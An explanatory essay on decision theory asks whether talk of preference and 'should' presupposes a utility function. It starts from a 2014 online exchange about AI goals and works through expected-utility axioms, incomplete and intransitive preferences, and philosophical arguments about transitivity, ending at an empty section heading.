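# Do "preference" and "should" presuppose a utility function?

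## The claim and the terms it uses

A utility function assigns a number to each thing an agent might choose or bring about, with higher numbers for things the agent ranks higher. Economists use utility functions to model what people buy, and decision theorists use them to work out what someone ought to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Both usually treat the numbers as a summary of preferences the person already has. Some people make the stronger claim that talk of what someone prefers or should do makes sense only if a utility function underlies it.

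A commenter on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality, stated this stronger view in 2014, during an exchange about what goal to give an artificial intelligence (AI). The commenter proposed pointing the AI at a human being, or at a computer copy of a human brain, and having it work out that human's utility function and maximize it. Another participant objected that humans have no utility function for the AI to find. This critic wrote that human preferences can be circular, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A (the critic reported often having such preferences), and that they shift with arbitrary factors such as how a choice is framed. The critic added that people care about what they know as well as about what happens. For example, someone on holiday may pay to learn early whether a job application has succeeded, even knowing that the news can't affect any decision.

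The commenter held their position, arguing that paying for useless news fits a utility function because uncertainty makes people nervous, which is unpleasant. Circular choices show that a person chooses badly, but they don't settle what the person ultimately wants. The chess computer Deep Blue often played suboptimal moves, and it is still fair to describe it as playing to win.

When the critic asked for evidence that people have such a hidden function, the commenter appealed to intuition, saying it seemed that "the very concept of 'preference' is incompatible with e.g. intransitivity". The commenter held that, to whatever degree people have preferences at all, those preferences satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. These axioms, set out in 1944, are conditions on the ranking of risky options that guarantee a utility function. The commenter argued similarly about "should".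 If it makes sense to say that a woman should do something, "there must be a utility function according to which she should do it".

The commenter admitted that these are philosophical assumptions with no further formal justification, and added that all reasoning ends in such assumptions if one asks "why" often enough. An opponent could disprove them only by deriving something absurd from them (reductio ad absurdum) or by producing a different set of assumptions that is better in some sense.

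The commenter also offered an unfinished definition of an agent's utility function. Write I(A, U) for the intelligence that agent A displays if one takes U to be its goal. The utility function of A is then the U that makes it most probable that I(A, U) exceeds I(R, U), where R is an agent picked at random. In other words, an agent's utility function is the goal it serves unusually well. The commenter expected a stable answer only for intelligent agents and thought that simple functions might need extra weight. The argument for the definition was that it agreed with intuitions about what it means for an agent to have a utility function, so this argument also relies on intuition.

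### Preferences, lotteries and numbers

Suppose Mira can get to work by bicycle, bus or car. She has a *preference* for the bicycle over the bus if she ranks the bicycle higher, and she is *indifferent* between them if she ranks them equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes a preference from the impersonal judgment that cycling is better than taking the bus, because a preference belongs to somebody. It also distinguishes a preference from liking to cycle, because a preference compares two things.

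*Transitivity* is the condition that if Mira finds the bicycle at least as good as the bus, and the bus at least as good as the car, then she finds the bicycle at least as good as the car. She could easily violate it by preferring the bicycle to the bus for the exercise, the bus to the car because she can read on it, and the car to the bicycle because it keeps her dry. *Completeness* is the condition that for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. People can violate completeness without noticing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who already knows which option she likes best does not have to decide how the others compare. If Mira always cycles, she may never have decided how the bus and the car compare.

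In decision theory, a *lottery* is any option whose outcome depends on chance, with a given probability for each outcome. The bus is a lottery if it has a 90% chance of getting Mira to work on time and a 10% chance of getting her there late. Two of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern lotteries only. *Independence* requires that her preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. So if she prefers the bicycle to the bus, she must also prefer "bicycle if this coin lands heads, car if it lands tails" to "bus if heads, car if tails". *Continuity* requires that if she ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. So if she ranks a punctual bus above the bicycle and the bicycle above a late bus, there must be some risk of lateness at which she is indifferent between taking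 the bus and cycling.

There are two kinds of utility function. An *ordinal* utility function only has to give higher numbers to the options she ranks higher. If she ranks bicycle, bus and car in that order, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1 or 500, 2 and 1, because the sizes of the gaps don't matter. An *expected* utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the lotteries she ranks higher have higher probability-weighted averages. Suppose the punctual bus gets 100 and the late bus 0, and she is indifferent between bus and bicycle when the risk of lateness is 5 per cent. The bicycle must then get 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95. At the actual risk of 10 per cent, the bus averages 90, so she cycles. Here the sizes of the gaps matter because they reflect which risks she would take. The commenter invokes this second kind of function by appealing to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

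The commenter meant a function over whole possible universes and insisted that it was not a function over choices. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes a closely related view, which it calls "reductive utility", that a rational agent's preferences come down to a function from complete physical configurations of the universe to real numbers. The essay argues against this as one particular view of expected utility theory. Mira could satisfy every axiom above when ranking her three ways of getting to work without having any attitude to complete universes, so the commenter's version requires much more than her example provides.

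### How "utility" changed its meaning

Economists once largely agreed that people act in pursuit of pleasure, which they called "utility". On this view, a person preferred X to Y if and only if X yielded more pleasure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately and that social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons, which made preference the basic notion. When von Neumann and Morgenstern later brought back numbers whose differences were meaningful, they used them to represent a preference ordering, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts.

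The older meaning of "utility" is still in use. Friedman (2009), in *ambiguity of utility*, observes that economists' conclusions often depend on an assumption, sometimes unstated, that maximizing utility in the economist's sense also maximizes it in the philosopher's sense.

In the old sense of "utility", "preference presupposes utility" was close to a definition, since economists explained preference by utility. In the modern sense, a utility function is constructed from preferences, so Mira's utility function can't be what makes it possible for her to have preferences. The most one could claim is that wherever there are preferences, there is also a function that matches them. The commenter relied on the modern theorem, but the Deep Blue comparison suggests something richer, because winning is a goal that explains the machine's moves and doesn't just summarize them. An argument from the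 axioms to a matching function does not by itself show that there is such a goal.

### Two uses of "should"

"Should" can be *instrumental* or *moral*. An instrumental "should" concerns the means to an aim someone has. If Mira wants to be at her desk by nine, she should take the ten past eight bus, but this no longer applies if she drops the aim. A moral "should" doesn't depend on her wishes. If she has promised to drive a neighbour to hospital, she should do so whether or not she feels like it.

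The commenter's example was that somebody should build a friendly AI, meaning an AI that would act for the good of human beings. This could be advice to a person who wants a good future, or it could state a duty. The commenter seems to have meant the first, instrumental use, because they argued elsewhere in the exchange that a designer whose utility function is U would choose to build an AI that maximizes U, since an AI built to maximize anything else would almost certainly bring about less U. A link between this kind of "should" and the agent's preferences is plausible from the start. It is much less clear whose utility function a moral "should" would refer to, since Mira's own function may rank breaking the promise first.

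### The argument step by step

Set out in premises, and without the commenter's hedges, the position looks like this:

1. Only transitive attitudes are preferences.
2. Whoever has preferences also satisfies the remaining axioms: completeness, independence and continuity.
3. Preferences that satisfy all the axioms have a utility function.
4. "Should" always refers to some utility function.
5. One can oppose these assumptions only by reductio or by offering a better set of assumptions.

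Premises 1 to 3 together imply that anyone who has preferences has a utility function. Premise 3 is an undisputed theorem, so whether the argument is sound depends on premises 1 and 2.

Premise 2 gets the least support. The commenter went from the remark about intransitivity to the whole set of axioms in a single sentence, although transitivity is only one of them. It may well be close to nonsense to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but that doesn't imply that Mira must be able to compare every pair of options or treat risk as independence requires. She wouldn't be contradicting herself, for example, if she had never compared the bus with the car.

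Premise 4 does not follow from the first three. Someone could accept that preferences always come with a utility function and deny that moral duties have anything to do with one. Someone could also doubt that real people have utility functions and still think that "should" means "would score highest on the correct scale of value". The forum post *Against utility functions* recommends keeping the term "utility function" for computer programs and using "good", "better" and "the best" for human beings. If that advice is workable, people can compare and recommend things without utility numbers, contrary to premise 4.

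Premise 5 is about how to argue over the other four. A critic of premises 1, 2 and 4 could accept it. But it puts the burden of proof on the critic and leaves open what would make a rival set of assumptions "better".

The list leaves out the commenter's hedge that people are only approximately rational, and so have preferences and utility functions only approximately. This makes the position more believable, since a few circular choices no longer mean that Mira has no preferences. It also makes the position harder to test, because a defender can treat any particular circle as a place where the approximation fails, and the commenter gave no figure for how much failure would be too much.

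### What "presupposes" could mean

The claim that preference presupposes a utility function could mean at least three things. Mira's circular preferences (bicycle over bus, bus over car, car over bicycle) show how much these meanings differ.

On the *constitutive claim*, whatever attitudes she has toward the three are not preferences, just as a four-sided figure is not a triangle. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who in 1976 compared preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a number for a thing's length could mean, so we have to interpret "longer than" as transitive. Davidson held that the same is true of "preferred to".

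The established use of "preference" does not settle the matter in Davidson's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four properties that writers usually take to be part of the meaning of preference and indifference. If you prefer A to B, you don't also prefer B to A, and you aren't indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between A and B, you are also indifferent between B and A. And you are indifferent between A and itself. Circular Mira meets all four conditions, and transitivity is not on the list. Economists have long used the word this way. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory often cannot reflect people's "existing preferences", even approximately, because utility requires transitivity. If the constitutive claim were true, an intransitive preference would be a contradiction in terms, and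 May's argument doesn't read like one. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, describes complete and transitive preferences as the starting assumption of modern social choice theory (the study of how groups can combine their members' rankings) and then discusses how people depart from it. This is evidence about how competent users talk. A defender of the constitutive claim can reply that they talk loosely, but then the claim is a proposal to tighten the concept, and it needs a reason beyond the meaning of the word.

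The *normative claim* is that Mira does have these preferences and is irrational to have them. This fits common usage better, and actual people with circular preferences do not refute it, any more than bad arithmetic refutes the rules of addition. But it is hard to combine with the constitutive claim, because if intransitive attitudes are never preferences, nobody can have the irrational preferences that the norm forbids. One compromise is to count a person's attitudes as preferences if they are transitive on the whole. A person whose attitudes were mostly circular would then have no preferences, while a person with an occasional circle would have some irrational ones. The commenter's talk of approximation is compatible with this compromise.

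The weakest of the three is a claim about *description*: some utility function fits the agent's preferences, whatever is going on in the agent's head. This is false for Mira's circular preferences if we take them at face value. The bicycle would need a higher number than the bus, the bus a higher number than the car, and the car a higher number than the bicycle, which is impossible. The claim becomes true again if we may describe her options in more detail, but the critic in the exchange complained that with enough added detail one can fit a function to any behaviour.

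All three claims occur in the commenter's few lines. The word "incompatible" expresses the constitutive claim. The commenter also saw no meaningful definition of instrumental rationality without a utility function, which is closer to the normative claim, and held that a utility function can be defined for any agent, which is closest to the descriptive one. The difference between these claims became important when the critic described a more realistic human being, with a set of mental modules that have intransitive leanings and a slower, more rational system that sometimes steps in to stop the person from losing money through circular choices. A strict defender of the constitutive claim would have to say that such a being has no preferences, or at least that its modules have none. The commenter answered instead that such beings have a utility function, and compared them to a chess program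 that sometimes gives check by reflex and sometimes searches ten moves deep. On this view, the program's utility function is winning the game, even though not every move is rational. This answer keeps preferences transitive by locating them somewhere other than in the choices, so observing circular choices can't refute it directly.

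## What a utility function is and when a ranking has one

Several theorems fit premise 3, that preferences satisfying all the axioms have a utility function. They start from different axioms and yield different kinds of function, some much weaker than the one the commenter had in mind.

### Finite lists of options

If Mira has a complete and transitive ranking of a finite list of options, we can define an ordinal utility function by assigning each option the number of options on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If she ranks the bicycle above the bus and the bus above the car, the bicycle gets 3, the bus 2 and the car 1. If she is instead indifferent between the bus and the car, both get 2.

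These numbers always match her ranking. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is also at least as good as everything Y is at least as good as, so X's count can't be lower than Y's. If she strictly prefers X to Y, X's count is higher, because X is included in its own count but not in Y's. The match also requires completeness. If she had never compared the bus with the car, each would still get a number, which would imply a comparison she has never made.

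Conversely, if a single function matches a ranking exactly, the ranking must be complete and transitive, since one of any two numbers is at least as great as the other, and "at least as great as" is transitive. So for a finite list, "Mira has an ordinal utility function" means only that Mira's ranking is complete and transitive.

A person can pick a favourite without having a utility function. On the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Phil Price argued that anyone who wants to choose the best of several phones needs a function that puts them all on one scale. A reader replied that to pick phone A, a buyer only has to prefer it to B, C and D. The buyer's preferences among B, C and D could be circular. No utility function would then fit the buyer's preferences among all four, but the buyer would still know which phone to get.

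### When there are too many options to list

Counting fails for an infinite collection, because an option may be at least as good as infinitely many others. If the options are *countable*, meaning they can be listed as first, second, third and so on, Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, numbers them one at a time, placing each correctly among those already numbered. If the bus has 0 and the bicycle 1, and Mira ranks the tram between them, the tram gets ½. An option between the bus and the tram could then get ¼. There is always room, because between any two numbers there is another. Any two options have their numbers after finitely many steps, so the finished function ranks every pair correctly.

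Some collections are too large for any list. If time is infinitely divisible, the lengths of time between zero and 24 hours are one example. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu used such a collection to show that a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function. His example was a *lexicographic* ranking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* defines as one that gives absolute priority to one good over another. Suppose Mira always prefers more sleep to less, however small the difference, and cares whether she gets one cup of coffee or two only when the amounts of sleep are equal.

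Dean proves in a few lines that no utility function represents this ranking. Suppose a function *u* did. For each amount of sleep *a*, Mira prefers two cups to one, so *u*(*a*, two cups) is greater than *u*(*a*, one cup), and there is an interval between them. For any longer sleep *b*, she prefers *b* with one cup to *a* with two, so the whole interval for *b* lies above the whole interval for *a*. No two intervals overlap. Every interval contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), so each amount of sleep would have a rational number of its own. But there are uncountably many amounts of sleep and only countably many rational numbers, so *u* can't exist.

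This is a problem for anyone who thinks that having preferences requires a utility function. Mira has a definite answer for every pair of options, and her answers never form a circle, so it is hard to believe that she has no preferences about sleep and coffee. A defender can reply that premise 3 mentions *all* the axioms and that her ranking breaks one of them, continuity. Continuity here means, roughly, that preferences don't jump when the options change by tiny amounts. Mira prefers eight hours and a second of sleep with one cup to eight hours with two cups, and she still would if the extra second were a thousandth of a second, but if both options give exactly eight hours, she prefers two cups. Debreu also proved that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of ordinary bundles of goods always has a utility function. So the reply is correct, but it makes continuity a requirement for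 having preferences, and the intuition that circular preferences make no sense doesn't support that requirement.

The need for a third condition is easy to miss. *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* (Varma 1989) criticizes a finance textbook by Fama and Miller for treating comparability and transitivity as sufficient. The mistake may be harmless in practice. If Mira measured her sleep in whole minutes, she would have finitely many options, and counting would again give her a utility function. The mistake matters more for the commenter, whose utility function ranges over whole possible universes. If there is a continuum of those, a complete and transitive ranking of them need not have a utility function.

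### Lotteries and expected utility

Even two outcomes give a continuum of lotteries, one for each probability between 0 and 1. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns rankings of lotteries, and its axioms are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries, together with continuity (some lottery over the best and worst of three options ranks equal to the middle one) and independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion doesn't change how they rank). The theorem is that Mira's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign numbers to outcomes so that she always ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers.

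To see how to find the numbers, suppose Mira has a day off and would most like to spend it at the beach, then at a museum, then at home. We set the beach at 1 and home at 0. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 for water's freezing and boiling points. We then offer her a choice between the museum for certain and a lottery between the beach and home. She takes the lottery if it gives a 90% chance of the beach, but chooses the museum if it gives a 20% chance. Continuity guarantees that she is indifferent at some chance in between. Suppose that chance is 60%. The museum then gets 0.6, because the lottery averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

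So far we have only defined the three numbers. The theorem implies that they also rank every other lottery correctly. Suppose a lottery gives Mira a 30% chance of the beach, a 50% chance of the museum and a 20% chance of home. Its average utility is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, the same as the museum's, so she should be indifferent between the two. The axioms ensure that she is. She is indifferent between the museum and a lottery with a 60% chance of the beach and a 40% chance of home, so by independence she doesn't mind if we replace the museum with that lottery. The museum's 50% then splits into another 30% for the beach and another 20% for home. This gives her a 60% chance of the beach and a 40% chance of home in total, which she ranked level with the museum, so by transitivity she is indifferent between the original lottery and the museum. We can reduce any lottery over the three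 outcomes to a lottery between the beach and home in this way, and she prefers whichever reduced lottery gives her a better chance of the beach.

Adding up the percentages assumes that Mira cares only about the overall chances, not the number of draws. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw would violate this assumption. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, lists it as a fifth axiom, *reduction*. Other presentations build it into the definition of a lottery.

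The method also covers outcomes outside the original range. If Mira likes a concert even more than the beach, we look for a lottery between the concert and home that she likes exactly as much as the beach. If that lottery gives an even chance of each, the concert gets 2, since half of 2 is 1. If she is indifferent between staying at home and an even chance of the beach or the dentist, the dentist gets −1.

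Continuity is needed here too, as it was in the sleep and coffee example. Suppose there are just three outcomes: death, living with nothing and living with £100. Someone always prefers the lottery with the smaller chance of death and considers money only when the chances of death are equal. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence. But Debreu's argument applies, with chances of death in place of hours of sleep, so no function of any kind represents the ranking.

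### What the numbers mean

We can choose the zero and the unit freely, and Mira's preferences determine everything else. If we multiply all her numbers by 100 and add 20, the beach gets 120, the museum 80 and home 20. The 60–40 lottery now averages 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 20 = 80, which still equals the museum's number. The difference between home and the museum is still 60% of the difference between home and the beach. But the museum's number has gone from 60% of the beach's to two thirds of it. That ratio has no meaning, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C (in Fahrenheit the two temperatures are 68 and 50).

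A change that keeps the order of the numbers but alters the relative sizes of the gaps can misrepresent preferences involving gambles. Squaring Mira's original numbers gives the beach 1, the museum 0.36 and home 0. The order is the same, but an even chance of the beach or home now averages 0.5, which puts it above the museum, although she prefers the museum.

The gaps between the numbers depend on how she feels about taking chances as well as how much she likes each outcome. If she dislikes taking chances, she will want a high chance of the beach before she gives up the museum, and this raises the museum's number. In *Decision Theory*, Bradley (2014) reports that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen objected to expected utility because it mixes these two attitudes.

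### Two kinds of function over lotteries

An ordinal utility function over lotteries only has to give higher numbers to preferred lotteries. An expected utility function must also give each lottery the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The course notes *Utility Theory* therefore list these two requirements as separate conditions.

Suppose Omar also scores the beach 1, the museum 0.6 and home 0, but he is cautious. He values a lottery halfway between its average score and its worst possible score. The museum for certain is worth 0.6 to him. An 80% chance of the beach and a 20% chance of home averages 0.8, but the worst outcome scores 0, so he values it at 0.4 and chooses the museum. Now suppose a coin toss will first decide whether he has to stay at home, whichever option he chooses. The museum option then averages 0.3 with a worst score of 0, so he values it at 0.15.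 The beach lottery now gives him a 40% chance of the beach, so it averages 0.4 with a worst score of 0, and he values it at 0.2. He therefore switches to the beach lottery, which violates independence.

Omar ranks all the lotteries by a single number, so his ranking is complete and transitive, and that number is an ordinal utility function over lotteries. But whether or not his caution is reasonable, he has no expected utility function. His first choice requires the museum's utility to be greater than 0.8 times the beach's plus 0.2 times home's, and his second choice requires it to be smaller.

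The claim that preference presupposes a utility function is ambiguous between these two kinds. The commenter wrote that there must be a utility function according to which a woman should do something. Omar's halfway number would meet that requirement if any function will do, but not if the commenter meant the function in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Getting from a function like Omar's to expected utility requires a separate argument for independence, which the commenter's remark about intransitivity doesn't provide.

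### When nobody supplies the probabilities

Mira knew the chances in her lotteries, which von Neumann and Morgenstern treated as objective (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*), but nobody can tell her the objective chance that a stranger is honest. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. In his theory an option is an *act*, which assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world, such as "beach if it is dry, home if it rains". If Mira would rather get a prize if the weather is dry than get the same prize if her train is punctual, she counts as thinking dry weather more likely. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker 2020) sets out his six axioms for acts with finitely many consequences. The axioms yield exactly one probability function, and a utility function that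 is fixed apart from its zero and unit. The sixth axiom requires events that can be divided without end, so it excludes a world with finitely many states, but Abdellaoui and Wakker prove the theorem from weaker conditions that allow some finite cases. Since the theorem doesn't need the sixth axiom at full strength, that axiom is a tool of the proof, and it would be strange to count it as part of the meaning of "preference".

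Savage also needs preferences over every possible combination of states and consequences, including absurd ones. In Bradley's life insurance example, "my family gets the money and I am dead" is a consequence, so Savage's theory includes an act that produces it in states where I am alive. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, using mathematics by Ethan Bolker, avoided this by having people rank propositions, such as "I take the bus" or "it rains". A proposition's value is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. In Jeffrey's theory, unlike in Savage's, preferences don't generally determine a single probability function.

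### Incomplete and imprecise rankings

All the functions so far require completeness. Suppose Mira can't say exactly how likely the beach would have to be to make up for missing the museum. She prefers the museum if the chance is 40% or less and the lottery if it is 70% or more. In between, she has no preference, but she isn't indifferent either. If she were indifferent at 55%, raising the chance to 56% would make her choose the lottery, and it doesn't.

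Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory for people like her that still uses a single function. If she prefers one lottery to another, the preferred one has a higher average, but a higher average doesn't imply a preference. For example, the function could assign the museum 0.55. A 60% chance of the beach would then have a higher average than the museum, although she has no preference between the two, so nobody could recover her preferences from this function alone. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems, which was false as stated but holds under a stronger form of continuity.

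Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, used a set of utility functions instead. One lottery is at least as good as another if and only if its average utility is at least as high according to *every* function in the set. For Mira, two functions are enough. Both give the beach 1 and home 0, but one gives the museum 0.4 and the other gives it 0.7. At a 30% chance of the beach, the museum scores higher than the lottery on both functions, and at 80% the lottery scores higher on both. At 60%, the lottery scores higher on one function and lower on the other, so she has no preference. Dubra and colleagues proved that such a set exists whenever a transitive but possibly incomplete ranking satisfies independence and a slightly strengthened continuity axiom, provided the collection of prizes is mathematically well behaved (a compact metric space).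 They found a hint of the idea in von Neumann and Morgenstern, who conceded in their book that people may not always be able to decide between two options and mentioned a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" for that case.

*A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno 2017) joins the two approaches by showing that one can choose the set so that every function in it respects all of the person's strict preferences, as Aumann's single function does. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti 2022) considers lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes. The theorem still holds if the outcomes these lotteries draw on are countable, but if they are uncountable, some rankings satisfy the axioms and have no such set of functions.

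Hara, Ok and Riella (2019), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, showed that even without transitivity, a preference has a kind of expected utility representation if it satisfies independence and every option is at least as good as itself. Leonetti states a version with a family of sets of functions, in which one lottery is at least as good as another if each set contains at least one function that ranks the first at least as high as the second.

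Circular Mira fits this pattern. Suppose three things matter to her. From best to worst, she ranks the options bicycle, bus, car for exercise; bus, car, bicycle for having something to read or listen to; and car, bicycle, bus for speed. If she compares two options at a time and prefers whichever wins on at least two counts, she prefers the bicycle to the bus, the bus to the car and the car to the bicycle. Each consideration can have its own utility function, and the family can consist of the three possible pairs of these functions. An option wins on at least two counts exactly when every pair contains a function that favours it, so the family represents her circular preferences.

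The sets of functions could help defend the commenter, because they give even a person with gaps in her preferences something like a utility function. But if a family of sets also counts, then circular preferences have "a utility function" too, and the commenter's remark that preference is incompatible with intransitivity is no longer connected to utility. If only a single function counts, then Mira, with her gap between 40% and 70%, has no utility function, although she plainly prefers the beach to the museum.

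Numbers can also represent rankings that are imprecise because a person doesn't notice or care about small differences. Suppose Mira prefers shorter journeys but ignores differences of three minutes or less. She is indifferent between 20 and 22 minutes and between 22 and 24, but she prefers 20 to 24. Her indifference isn't transitive, so no ordinal utility function fits. But if a journey's utility is minus its length in minutes, she prefers one journey to another exactly when its utility is more than 3 higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "just noticeable difference" representation and describes looser versions. In the loosest, the threshold may vary with both options being compared. For a finite set of options, a representation of this loosest kind exists if and only if her strict preferences contain no cycles. Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation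 of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, gave lotteries intervals of utility instead of single numbers, which allows for incomplete preferences under risk.

### Preferences first, numbers second

Each of these theorems starts with preferences and derives numbers from them. In the discussion under Price's post, Gelman described this as the standard procedure, in which one starts with axioms about preferences and shows that anyone who satisfies them has an implicit utility function. In the earlier example, the museum's utility is 0.6 because Mira was indifferent between the museum and a 60% chance of the beach.

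*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares utility with length. A pencil is 19 centimetres or 7.48 inches long, and both numbers depend on facts about the pencil that don't involve numbers. Similarly, whether utility numbers are right depends on facts about the person, and in von Neumann's method those facts are preferences. The textbook describes the method as applying the principle of maximizing expected utility backwards, because it works out what people want from what they would choose, rather than what they should choose from what they want. The method can fail to assign a number. For example, it would find none for the museum if Mira preferred the beach to the museum and the museum to home, but also preferred the museum to every lottery between the beach and home.

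Bradley adds that a utility function describes preferences numerically but neither explains nor justifies them. A defender of the commenter could object that, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if a matching expected utility function exists, so logic alone doesn't settle which comes first. Perhaps people have degrees of desire, and their preferences result from these. That is a possible theory of the mind, but the theorem is no evidence for it. Mira would get the same function even if she had copied her whole ranking from a friend, as long as the ranking satisfied the axioms.

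## Whether preferences must be transitive

The theorems that represent all of a person's preferences with one utility function assume that those preferences are transitive. According to Premise 1, a person must have transitive preferences to have preferences at all. If that is true, everyone who has preferences satisfies this assumption.

Transitivity rules out circles of strict preference, but it also applies to indifference. People can have intransitive indifference without any circle of strict preferences, as Mira did when she ignored small differences between journey times. The commenter's intuition was about circles, so such an example contradicts premise 1 as written but not the intuition.

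### Three jobs and no best one

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, wanted to state conditions that any rational set of preferences must meet, much as logic states conditions for rational belief. To discuss transitivity, they described a Mr S., who can become a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the full professorship to the associate, and the associate to the assistant, because in each case the prestige of the higher rank outweighs the $500 difference in salary. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because a $1,000 difference outweighs rank.

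Each comparison looks sensible. Davidson and colleagues argued that the whole set is still irrational, because a rational choice selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other, and Mr S. has no such option. Whichever job he takes, there is another he likes better. (They also had the department head charge him for each switch, which makes a separate argument about losing money.)

This argument assumes that Mr S. has these preferences and is at fault for having them. It therefore supports the normative claim but not premise 1, which says he has no such preferences. It also rules out only circles of strict preference, not every kind of intransitivity. If a person's strict preferences contain no circle, any finite list includes an option to which she prefers no other. If she starts at any option and keeps moving to one she prefers, she can never return to an option she has left, so she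 must eventually stop. This is true even if her indifference is intransitive.

Even against cyclic preferences, the argument applies only when all three jobs are available. Davidson returned to the problem in a 1985 essay, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004), about a tenant choosing among a large house at $1,000 a month, a medium one at $800 and a small one at $600. The tenant's preferences are cyclic, like Mr S.'s, but he can still choose when all three houses are available. He takes the large one, although he would take the small one if those two were the only options. Davidson admitted that he might have trouble explaining why it is irrational to let a third option make this difference.

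Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, offers another response: people like Mr S. can simply pick one of the jobs, since they can have good reason to take one without having a reason to take any particular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions that some real preferences can't guide a choice. Someone with a raffle ticket prefers the first prize to the second but doesn't get to choose between them.

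### The comparison with length

Davidson spent several years in the 1950s testing whether people choose as decision theory requires. He came to think that one could describe such experiments either as tests of whether the theory is true or, taking the theory for granted, as tests of whether the experimenter has found a good sign of what people prefer. On the second description, a subject whose choices go in a circle may have misread an option, changed their mind, or seen a difference between two options that the experimenter treated as the same.

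Davidson's comparison with length comes from a 1976 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). If we measured three sticks and found the first longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first, we would suspect that the ruler was faulty or that a stick had stretched. Davidson wanted us to be as reluctant to conclude that someone's preferences are circular. In another essay he compared preference with weight. It is hard to describe an experiment that would convince us that "heavier than" isn't transitive, and he thought the same was true of preference, though to a lesser degree.

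Davidson's point is weaker than the constitutive claim that people often draw from it. Just before the comparison with length, he declined to call decision theory necessarily true, or to say that it states part of what "prefer" means, saying he did not understand such statements. He described his point as a sceptical one about what could show the theory to be false. He also allowed that we could find or invent a meaning for numbers that measured intransitive lengths. This leaves a policy of reading people's preferences as transitive as far as one can. Patrick Suppes, who had worked with him on the 1955 paper, wrote in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (Suppes 1985) that the arguments in three of Davidson's articles, including the one with the comparison to weight, are incomplete.

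The comparison also comes close to assuming its conclusion. Everyone agrees that a single numerical scale requires transitivity. The dispute is over whether preferences must be measurable on such a scale, and someone who thinks that Mr S. has preferences but no utility function can accept everything Davidson wrote about sticks. Grüne-Yanoff (2008) also points out, in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, that we rely on the transitivity of "longer than" because a theory of rigid objects implies it and observation confirms that theory. Anyone who claims that preference is like length needs similar evidence about people.

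### Does "more" settle the matter?

According to Baumann, the philosopher John Broome argues from grammar and meaning that "better than" must be transitive. A property that comes in degrees has a comparative, as redness has "redder than", and Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* treats "better than" as the comparative of goodness. If A has more goodness than B, and B has more than C, then A has more than C.

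Broome's reasoning extends to preference only if "preferred" is the comparative of some property. The obvious candidate is being wanted. If "Mira prefers the bicycle to the bus" means that she wants the bicycle more, and she wants each of them to some definite degree, his reasoning applies. Baumann rejects the second condition. He holds that it makes sense to talk about how strongly someone desires an option only in comparison with other options, so desire has to be explained by preference. Utility numbers can't settle this in Broome's favour, since theorists derive them from preferences.

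Fixed amounts would not be enough anyway. Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, retells an example by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who is looking for a flat:

| | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 40 m² | garden | 5 minutes |
| Flat B | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| Flat C | 100 m² | brick wall | 30 minutes |

Mira prefers flat B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its view and commute. Each flat's size, view and commute stay the same whichever flat she compares it with. Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, uses cases like this to argue that unchanging values guarantee transitivity only if they also lie on a single line, like numbers. If a value consists of several numbers, and the better of two options is the one that scores higher on most of them, preferences can be circular,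 like Mira's.

Preferring whichever option wins on most counts is a poor rule, as Muñoz accepts, because it ignores the size of each win. A flat that is one square metre larger and one minute closer would beat a flat with a far better view. But the example only needs to be coherent to challenge an argument from meaning. Broome's reasoning holds for anything that comes in amounts on a single scale, and someone who doubts premise 1 doubts that preference comes in such amounts.

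### Differences too small to notice

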